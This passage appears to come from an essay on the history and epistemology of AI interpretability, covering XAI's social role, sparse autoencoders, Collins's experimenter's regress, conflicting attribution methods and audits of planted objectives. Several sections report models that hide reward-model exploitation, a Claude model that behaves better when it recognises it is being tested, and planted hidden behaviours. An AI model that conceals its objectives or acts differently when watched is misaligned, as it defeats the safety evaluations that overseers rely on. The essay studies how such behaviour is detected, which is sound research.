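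Nearly 60 of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 10 appear in the XAI collection, and only one co-wrote any of its 100 most-cited publications. Berkouk and colleagues see a division of labour in which leading AI researchers improve the models and other people explain them. Comparing XAI with other specialities would make the figures easier to interpret. If only 10 of the same 100 AI authors had published on robotics or privacy, for example, their limited presence in XAI would not be unusual.

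Berkouk and colleagues conclude that XAI is a subordinate "frontier space" that shields the developers of neural networks from the most direct criticism. XAI researchers respond to regulators, users and the press while the developers carry on with their work. Berkouk and colleagues think this also explains why XAI researchers keep producing new methods and have not agreed on how to test the existing ones. They contrast XAI with research on algorithmic fairness, where proofs that certain goals are incompatible changed the questions people asked. Comparable negative results about explanation methods have had little influence on XAI.

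They say that nobody planned this, and they write of what would follow "if this socio-political function were confirmed". This caution is necessary because calling the shield a function of XAI, and not just a side effect, implies that it helps to explain why the field exists or keeps growing. Evidence for that might be that companies and public funders spend more on XAI when criticism of AI increases, and that the criticism then dies down. Counts of papers and citations don't show either pattern or record anyone's motives. A doctor, for example, may have moved into XAI to find out whether a diagnostic model was safe to use. The study doesn't establish even the effect, because its publication data don't show that an explanation method reassured a regulator or rescued a product.

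The three researchers work at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and their 2024 abstract lists helping regulators among its aims. They end the 2025 article by urging public authorities to question the standards that researchers develop before any law is written. Bloor asked sociologists to apply their tenets to sociology, and it is fair to apply these researchers' analysis to their own work in the same way. People at a regulator have an interest in concluding that explainability is too political to leave to engineers. That conclusion may still be true, but stating it is itself a form of boundary-work.

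At a conference in July 2024, they made the stronger claim that the growth of XAI had produced almost no controversy. That is hard to reconcile with the criticisms by Lipton and Krishnan, or with their own 2025 article, which reports complaints from inside and outside the field about vague definitions and fragile methods. The claim is more defensible if it means that few people disputed treating explanation as a technical problem. In 2024 they also wrote of the "opportunistic methodologies" of AI practitioners, but in 2025 they denied that XAI researchers follow any conscious strategy. The later position fits the data better, because the data contain no evidence about motives.

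Knorr Cetina's concept of epistemic cultures is more useful here than Gieryn's concept of boundary-work, which explains little of this history because XAI researchers kept hardly anyone out. Jacovi describes XAI communities in many disciplines that seldom interact or publish in the same places. Even when these communities draw on the same subject, they read different work. For example, the philosophy papers that XAI philosophers cite most are not the ones that XAI computer scientists cite. XAI therefore looks like several epistemic cultures that share a name, which is probably one reason its members struggle to agree on definitions.

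### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found in *Mechanistic?* that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses. The narrow technical sense covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. For example, given the sequence "ABABA", a language model may predict "B" because some components find an earlier "A" and others retrieve what came after it. A researcher can test this by altering those components and checking whether the prediction changes. The broad technical sense includes any study of a model's internals, even one that only reports which units are active when a text mentions Paris. In the narrow cultural sense, the term covers all work by the mechanistic interpretability community. In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

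Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. At the time, machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Several teams had published evidence that saliency maps could mislead, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps. This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, but it also reflected a real technical difference, because Olah's group tried to work out the steps between pixels and output, which saliency maps leave out. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach crucial and novel within computer vision.

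In 2021 the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016. They had trained simple classifiers on internal activity to see what information it contained, linked single units to grammar or sentiment, and in some cases altered units to see what happened. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences. The newcomers mostly came from outside NLP, and many wanted to understand language models because they feared such systems could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

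Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do most good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers complained publicly when newcomers from the mechanistic interpretability community began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, and others said the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Many NLP researchers then adopted the "mechanistic interpretability" label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives, since students were keen on the topic and funders were looking for people to support. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't compare researchers who received such grants with those who didn't.

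Part of this history fits Gieryn's account closely. Researchers distinguished mechanistic interpretability from work on saliency maps by its methods. Methods did not distinguish it well from NLP research, and researchers changed how they described the field. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Researchers in the field have since returned to saliency methods as one of their ordinary tools.

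The guide also counted activation patching as mechanistic. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Yet the guide left out the paper Nanda credited for the technique, in which researchers had used it to edit a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that the distinction had broken down. The distinction may be more consistent than they allow, because editing a model and understanding it are different aims, and Nanda's team made the same distinction again in 2025.

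Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that mechanistic interpretability researchers, when accused of rediscovering earlier work, replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. Their stated aim was more ambitious than that of most NLP work. They wanted to recover the whole algorithm, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are closer to the NLP side, partly agree. They accept that the mechanistic researchers tested claims about attention more often by intervening in the model, and that the work on "ABABA" patterns went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of components interact. They also describe the split as a historical accident. Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" before his group had much to do with NLP, so he can't have meant it to exclude people in that field.

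The cultural definition is circular because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic camp if its lead authors entered research through that community, so the label is bound to follow people's social ties. They also rely on papers, social media posts and their own knowledge of the field. Knorr Cetina could say how two laboratories justified their claims because she had watched people work in them. Comparable fieldwork among interpretability researchers seems to be rare or absent, so we can only guess whether the two camps are separate epistemic cultures. They use much the same tools, and differed most clearly in how they checked results, one through forum comments and the other through peer review.

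A small study by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is relevant to that difference. None of the ten safety papers he coded cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. But only two of the ten were about mechanistic interpretability, and he was the only coder and had no comparison group from mainstream machine learning.

The camps have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and smaller organisations. They include Atticus Geiger, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with using activation patching on neural networks two years before the paper that Nanda cited.

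### The retreat from full reverse-engineering

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on practical safety problems and measure its progress on specific tasks. It said this work was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the wording was unimportant.

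Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to a single concept, which would get around polysemanticity. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on the technique. At first they measured how accurately it reproduced the original activity with few patterns, and they improved the scores without learning whether the method was useful. When they then tried it on tasks, they predicted that a classifier built on these patterns would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

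Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that sparse autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and need ideas. When they already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools do better. These include linear probes, which are basic classifiers trained on internal activity, and steering vectors, which are the differences in internal activity between contrasting prompts. Anthropic used steering vectors when its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Subtracting a vector for test awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

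These results weakened the technical case for a separate field, since NLP researchers had been using probes for years. The team still sees value in the community, arguing that people who have done mechanistic interpretability share skills, tools and "tastes" useful for other safety work. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow cultural definition, except that the team no longer minds whether anyone calls the work mechanistic.

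The team cut back on sparse autoencoders, a technique in which they had invested heavily, partly because a prediction they had made about it largely failed. The technique had succeeded at one kind of task, but the team judged that this didn't justify the amount of effort the field was putting in. That judgement depended on their goals. They want the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. They also want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the chance that AGI is only two to five years away. A team with more time could have taken the same results as a reason to improve the method.

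The role of funding is harder to judge. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the AI safety community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and that the field might lose some of its funding as a result. Interest in the most ambitious version has fallen, but commercial money has arrived. Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reported that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* presents interpretability as a way to steer how models learn during training. Investors who fund products are likely to favour practical aims.

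That investment can't explain Nanda's change of mind, however. *Neel Nanda*, his page at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious work to mid-2024. His team works for a company, which may prefer research with visible uses, but showing that this influenced the team would require budgets and records of hiring decisions. On present evidence, the test results and the team's sense of urgency better explain its change of direction.

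Money and training places may have more effect on how far the change spreads. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Nanda has supervised about 50 researchers through MATS, where applications have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* already gives "pragmatic interpretability" its own category and estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it full time. The category is loose, since the names listed under it include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive.

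Critics objected to the new aims and to how long researchers had taken to adopt them. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who must always justify their work by its expected impact will miss the deepest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome had been foreseeable and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, warns that once researchers compare interpretability tools with simpler methods on practical tasks, only the work that wins those comparisons will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

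Google DeepMind's team concedes that full reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, but wants the approach judged by its results on tasks rather than by how closely its reconstruction matches the network. Researchers who want a complete account of the network have little reason to accept that test, because a steering vector can pass it without explaining how the network works.

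## How anyone can tell that an explanation is correct

If an explanation is meant to match what a network computes, and not only to be useful, people need a way to check that it does. Physicists had a similar problem around 1970, when one of them reported a signal that nobody else could find. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute. He concluded that they judged an instrument by whether its results were correct, and judged the results by whether they came from a good instrument. He called this circularity the **experimenter's regress**.

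### Weber's bar

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, tiny disturbances of space that massive objects produce when they accelerate. The physicist Joseph Weber tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Noise also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber looked for peaks that appeared at the same time in two bars in different places. In 1969 he claimed to have found about seven a day. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, this rate was about a thousand times what Einstein's theory led physicists to expect. Six other experiments found no waves.

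Six failures sound decisive, but physicists disagreed about whether the six experiments were any good. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a commentary on Collins's account, notes that Weber criticised all of them and that some of his own opponents criticised five. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, drew a general argument from the dispute, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
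2. The only sure sign of a good detector is that it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if such waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they don't.
4. Physicists don't yet know whether such waves reach the Earth.
5. So they can't identify a good detector until they have settled the dispute, and they can't settle the dispute without a good detector.

The circle can be broken when there is an obvious test of whether a device works, which Weber's bar lacked. Collins also studied a scientist who had great trouble building a new type of laser, although he had built one before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepted that the circle was easy to break in that case, because a laser that vaporises concrete is obviously working.

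Physicists turned to other grounds for judging one another's work, including an experimenter's reputation, the prestige of his university, his personality and even his nationality. Collins inferred that no scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since people may use poor criteria while better ones are available. The dispute ended around 1975. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) identifies the turning point as a forthright attack on Weber by the physicist Richard Garwin. Others had treated their own negative results as ambiguous, since they might have lacked the skill to find the waves, but they became blunter after Garwin published.

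Experimenters can try to escape the circle by calibrating a detector, which means feeding it a known signal and checking that it registers. Some of Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded him to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. But the test works only if a pulse affects the bar in nearly the same way as a gravitational wave. One physicist objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the pulses. On this view, calibration ends a dispute only when people agree to stop questioning whether the test signal is an adequate substitute for the real one.

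Allan Franklin, of the University of Colorado, replied in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that physicists had ordinary reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. He reports that the critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and that they still found nothing when they ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data. Their own analysis could detect the calibration pulses, while Weber's could not, whoever used it. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences, and he had reported coincidences between two detectors from data taken four hours apart.

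The last two points damage Collins's argument most because they count against Weber whether or not gravitational waves reach the Earth. A single wave can't produce "simultaneous" peaks in recordings made four hours apart, so something was wrong with the analysis. The pulses are more open to Collins's objection. Weber argued that real waves lasted longer than his critics assumed and that his analysis was better at finding long ones. But Franklin reports that the physicist Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none. Nobody could rule out every possible difference between pulse and wave, but the critics had investigated the question rather than just agreeing to ignore it.

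Collins says that he never accused Weber's critics of irrationality or claimed that replication is impossible. When Franklin and Collins wrote about the dispute together in 2016, they agreed that acceptance of a scientific result has a social component, but they still disagreed about how to study the episode and what the people in it had intended. The useful demand that remains from the regress is that anyone who says an instrument works should be able to name a check whose result doesn't depend on the answer in dispute.

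### The same circle for explanation methods

An explanation method is also an instrument, and the argument needs few changes:

1. To find out, in terms a person can follow, how a network produced an output, an analyst needs a good explanation method.
2. The only sure sign of a good method is that its explanations are correct.
3. An explanation is correct if it matches what the network computes.
4. For a large network, nobody has an independent description of the computation to compare it with.
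5. So analysts can't identify a good method until they have correct explanations, and they can't identify correct explanations without a good method.

Machine-learning researchers have a large advantage over Weber's critics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about a network's training is hidden from the people who run it, who can record every weight and internal value and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Weber could not switch gravitational waves off, but an analyst can change one number inside a network and run it again.

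So the claim that correct results are the only sign of a good method seems too strong. Some explanations make predictions that anyone with access to the model can check. If the bank tells the refused applicant that it would have approved her with debts of 7,000 euros, an employee can enter 7,000 and see whether the model approves her. This is close to the case of the laser and the concrete. A chart that ranks her inputs by importance is harder to check, partly because "importance" may not yet have a definite meaning.

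### One score, two rankings

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 2*a* + 3*b*, and an applicant has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. Her score is 9. If the baseline is the score of a reference applicant, each input's contribution in this simple model is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the reference value:

contribution of *a* = 2 × (3 − reference value of *a*)

contribution of *b* = 3 × (1 − reference value of *b*)

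| Reference (*a*, *b*) | Reference score | Contribution of *a* | Contribution of *b* | Difference explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the reference is (0, 0), *a* matters most, but when it is (2, 0), *b* matters most. Only the reference differs between the two cases; the model, the applicant and the method are the same. Better access to the model wouldn't help anyone choose between the two explanations, because the model is already fully visible.

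The rankings are compatible because they answer different questions. The reference (0, 0) is suitable for asking how her whole score built up from nothing. If (2, 0) is the bank's typical customer, the second row shows why she scored 5 points more than that customer. Someone has to choose which question to ask, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The example supports only a small part of the relativist conclusion that the correct explanation is whatever people agree to accept. Once people agree on the reference, the answer is fixed. With (0, 0) as the reference, the contributions are 6 and 3, and a bank that reported 4 and 5 would be wrong even if all its customers were satisfied. People can also give reasons for or against a reference. An applicant with zero for every input may be impossible, while an average of approved applicants may suit a person who wants to know why she was refused.

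The freedom to choose the reference still matters in practice. In the third row, *a* contributes nothing, although raising it by 1 would add 2 points to her score. A bank that wanted to hide its use of *a* could pick that reference after seeing her application. The bank could rule this out by committing to one reference before it sees any applications.

Real models leave more room for choice than this one, because their inputs interact and are often correlated. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) write in *Why do explanations fail?* that explanations can differ even when analysts use the same method with different settings, or two programs meant to calculate the same quantity. They expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful to the model, because the two methods rest on different assumptions. Agreeing on a reference is therefore necessary but often not enough.

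### How practitioners dealt with disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what people did when explanation methods conflicted. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

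Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw numbers, because different methods measure different things. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*

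Suppose two methods each rank the top three inputs behind the loan refusal. The first lists missed payments, debt and short employment, in that order, and the second lists missed payments, short employment and income. The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is about 0.67. Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists, and missed payments is the only one, so rank agreement is about 0.33.

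Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods, using four datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which, if either, they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

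These figures describe a few dozen people in early 2022 and don't show how often practitioners disagree now, but they are a useful record of what professionals did before they had an accepted test. Like the physicists who judged a colleague by his university, many relied on what was familiar, in their case methods they already knew. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial. In one, bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the other it counted against it. The participant said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This is sensible if the explanation is right. But someone who chooses between methods this way will keep the one that confirms what they already believe about bankruptcy, and will miss cases in which the model has learned something strange.

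Another response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper by researchers working with the company Arthur, proposes letting engineers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. The paper takes no position on whether explanations are valuable in general, and treats them as one signal among several for finding faults. That caution is wise, because agreement is weaker evidence when a model has been trained to produce it. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can trust a pattern seen through several kinds of microscope, since it would be an extraordinary coincidence if such different instruments all produced the same illusion. But if an engineer has trained a model so that two methods agree about it, the training already explains their agreement. Both methods might be right about the new model, but it would take some other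 check to find out.

### Checks that a method can fail

Franklin's ordinary checks have close counterparts in machine learning. One is to test whether a method gives much the same answer when there is nothing to find, as Weber's did with recordings made four hours apart. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heat maps over images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes in the input, did change.

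The check avoids the regress because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct map, but it can only expose failures. A method could respond to every weight in the network and still give a misleading picture of how the weights work together. Not every resemblance should count as a failure, because an image network's layout makes it respond to edges even before training. The methods that failed had often produced convincing pictures because they outlined the objects in an image, much as an edge detector would.

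In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues repeated the exercise for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into nameable patterns. They applied the technique to language models with random weights. An automated measure of interpretability gave similar scores to patterns from the random and the trained models. Text has regularities of its own, and some of them survive in the activity of a random network, so the result doesn't show that the patterns found in trained models are illusions. But a high score is poor evidence that a pattern reflects anything the model learned, unless researchers also report the score for a random network.

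In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove limits on what attribution methods can establish. They consider methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A method is *complete* if its contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method assigns each input the contribution it would receive on its own. Researchers often cite these properties as reasons to trust SHAP.

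Suppose two models each have a single input *x*, and one calculates 2*x* while the other calculates 6*x* − *x*². Both give 8 for an applicant with *x* = 4 and 0 for a reference of *x* = 0, so any complete method must give *x* a contribution of 8 in both models. But if the applicant raises *x* to 5, her score rises to 10 in the first model and falls to 5 in the second. The contribution is correct by its own definition, but she can't use it to work out whether to raise or lower *x*.

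Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near a particular case, such as whether the output rises or falls with an input. They measure how reliably the user recognises each hypothesis when it is true, across all the models the user might be facing. If those models include reasonably complex neural networks, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. They cite researchers who, in a published study of clinical trials, took contributions close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which a zero contribution doesn't in general imply.

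The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in a class, so it leaves open whether attribution methods work better on the models banks actually use. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by finding failures on average as well, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Most attribution methods do identify a linear model correctly. In the formula 2*a* + 3*b*, for example, anyone can recover a weight by dividing an input's contribution by its difference from the reference, provided that difference isn't zero. The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes to an input.

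They advise stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. An analyst who wants to know whether raising *x* helps can try *x* = 5. This avoids the regress more thoroughly than any comparison of methods, because the question is about the model's output. The number of runs needed grows quickly when many inputs change together. Twenty inputs with only two values each have more than a million combinations.

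Queries of this kind settle questions about what a model does, but not about how it does it. Mechanistic researchers want to know how, but several accounts may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate circuit. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have more than one interpretation. Researchers can't make such a list for a large language model, so when they find a circuit, they usually can't tell whether another would pass the same test.

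Some of these rivals may be harmless, because a network can contain spare parts that do the same job, and two circuits may then both be real. Researchers can also rule out some rivals by suppressing one part of the network and measuring the effect. But showing that a circuit reproduces a behaviour does not show that it is the only one that does. Whether a network contains a single correct account before anyone interprets it is a separate question.

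### Planted objectives and blind audits

The regress depends on nobody knowing the right answer, so researchers can avoid it by building a model for which they already know the answer. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with reward models, programs that score answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to produce whatever it had learned reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read the replies, did not.

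The audit is the best available answer to the sceptic. The auditors didn't know what result to expect, so they couldn't adjust their methods until they got it. Their success also didn't depend on persuading anyone, because other people already knew the answer. The audit is weaker evidence for any single explanation method, because the successful teams could combine several techniques and search the training data for clues.

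The design is a form of calibration. The planted objective corresponds to the pulses that physicists sent into their bars, and the auditors' methods correspond to the detector. Gravitational-wave physicists later ran a blind test of this kind. In 2010 a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo detectors secretly added an artificial signal to the data. The other scientists knew that this might happen, but not whether it had. According to LIGO, they found the signal, estimated that noise would produce a similar one only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. They approved the paper before learning that the signal was artificial.

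When they opened it, some details didn't match, including the source's position in the sky. The error was in the software that had created the artificial signal, and the analysis gave the right values once the analysts allowed for it. This kind of risk is greater with planted models, because physicists could inspect and correct their software, but the people who train a model know only what they trained it to do. The network may have learned a slightly different objective, or reached the intended behaviour in a way nobody foresaw. The planted answer is therefore more reliable about what the model does than about how it works inside. An auditor who reports something unexpected could be wrong, or could have understood the model better than its makers.

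Collins's question about the stand-in also applies here. An audit that finds planted objectives is evidence about natural ones only if the two are alike in ways that affect the method. LIGO warned similarly in 2011 that the first real signal might look nothing like the exercise. The first one, in 2015, came from two merging black holes and was fairly similar to the planted event. But physicists had a detailed theory of what such mergers should look like, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a harmful objective would appear in a language model that acquired it by accident.

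Planted objectives may differ from natural ones because researchers usually plant an objective with a short burst of extra training on a narrow subject, while a natural one might form gradually as the model learns many other things. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such training. The change in internal activity revealed the subject of the training even when the models processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed these traces. A method that finds planted objectives might therefore be detecting traces of the training rather than the objective itself.

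*AuditBench* (2026) is further evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily it can be found. The researchers used different techniques to train one of 14 hidden behaviours into each of 56 language models. An automated investigator found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from documents describing them than from examples. It did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers, although tools that inspect the internals sometimes helped. If success varies this much between planted models, a single good result on one of them is weak evidence that a method would find a behaviour nobody planted.

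Franklin's reply to Collins applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when physicists doubt that a calibration signal is adequate, they put considerable effort into establishing that it is. AI researchers can do the same by planting objectives in many ways and checking which methods succeed with all of them. They can also measure false alarms by including models with nothing planted, as LIGO did by leaving open whether there would be any signal. Claims about ordinary models can be tested directly. For example, an auditor who thinks that a model has learned to flatter its users could write down how it will answer prompts that nobody has tried, and then try them. A successful prediction would support the claim about the model's behaviour, and the auditor would not have to assume that the model resembles one with a planted objective. However, the prediction would not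 show which of several circuits produced the flattery.

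## Whether explanations are found in the model or made by interpreters

When several circuits could account for a model's flattery, one of them may be the real explanation, and researchers may lack a test to identify it. Alternatively, the network may contain only numbers, which become an explanation when someone interprets them. Both views have serious defenders, who disagree about what researchers are doing when they report finding a concept inside a model.

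### Structure that researchers can extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations and that good methods extract them. They start from generalisation, a network's ability to handle cases outside its training data. A network that had only stored its examples couldn't do this, so one that generalises must have picked up regularities. Regularities can be described more briefly than the data, just as one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. They call the ideal account of what the network has learned its "ur-explanation".

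They then set a stricter standard than getting the outputs right. Suppose a pupil works out 12 × 15 by adding 120 and 60. Someone who explains the answer as 6 × 30 also gets 180, but has not described what the pupil did. In the same way, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's internal activity at each layer.

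A valid mechanistic explanation, on their definition, has four properties:

- It is *model-level*, so it concerns the network itself and not the chatbot or other software around it.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The model refused her in order to protect the bank" gives a purpose and leaves out the steps.
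- It is *falsifiable*, so evidence could count against it.

The second property is hard to establish because nobody can look at a network and see whether a feature exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new cases would also be a miracle if its internal representations did not roughly match things in the world. Similarly, they argue that if a researcher's explanation keeps predicting a network's activity, layer after layer, its success would be a miracle unless it roughly matched the ur-explanation.

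Success is weaker evidence than this suggests. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in an aether, and his theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. An experiment confirmed this, but physicists later gave up the aether. A realist can answer that Fresnel's equations survived, but that supports the relations between features better than the features themselves.

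Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has a single ur-explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the multiple circuits that Méloux and colleagues found. Their own standard doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. A complete list of the weights and operations matches the activity at every layer perfectly, but nobody would understand it. They can reply that an explanation must also be short enough for people to grasp, but how short depends on who wants it and what for. They accept this, writing that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, and that interpreting a network always involves choosing a level of precision.

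### Turning a spider into an ant

Interventions give the realist better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every layer passes on a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a given list disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change at one layer alters the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

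*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of (change in *h*<sub>final</sub> ÷ change in *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. Since both are lists, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a table of such ratios, called a Jacobian. Multiplying *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into word scores in the model's usual way gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. It also gives a direction for each word, which is a pattern of numbers that tends to make the model produce that word.

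Researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Their interpretability lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that depend on a similar unstated step, this kind of swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

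Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to reach the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, say that internal activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model get the thing wrong. The spider result meets all three conditions. It is hard to see how anyone's interpretation could have produced the 6, because nobody's reading of the lens enters the calculation.

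The method is much less reliable elsewhere. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers for the capital, language and continent changed to match, as expected if many parts of the network read the same representation. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Number words did badly, possibly because the model does small sums by another route or because its working representation of a number does not line up with the word for it.

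### Knowledge from somewhere

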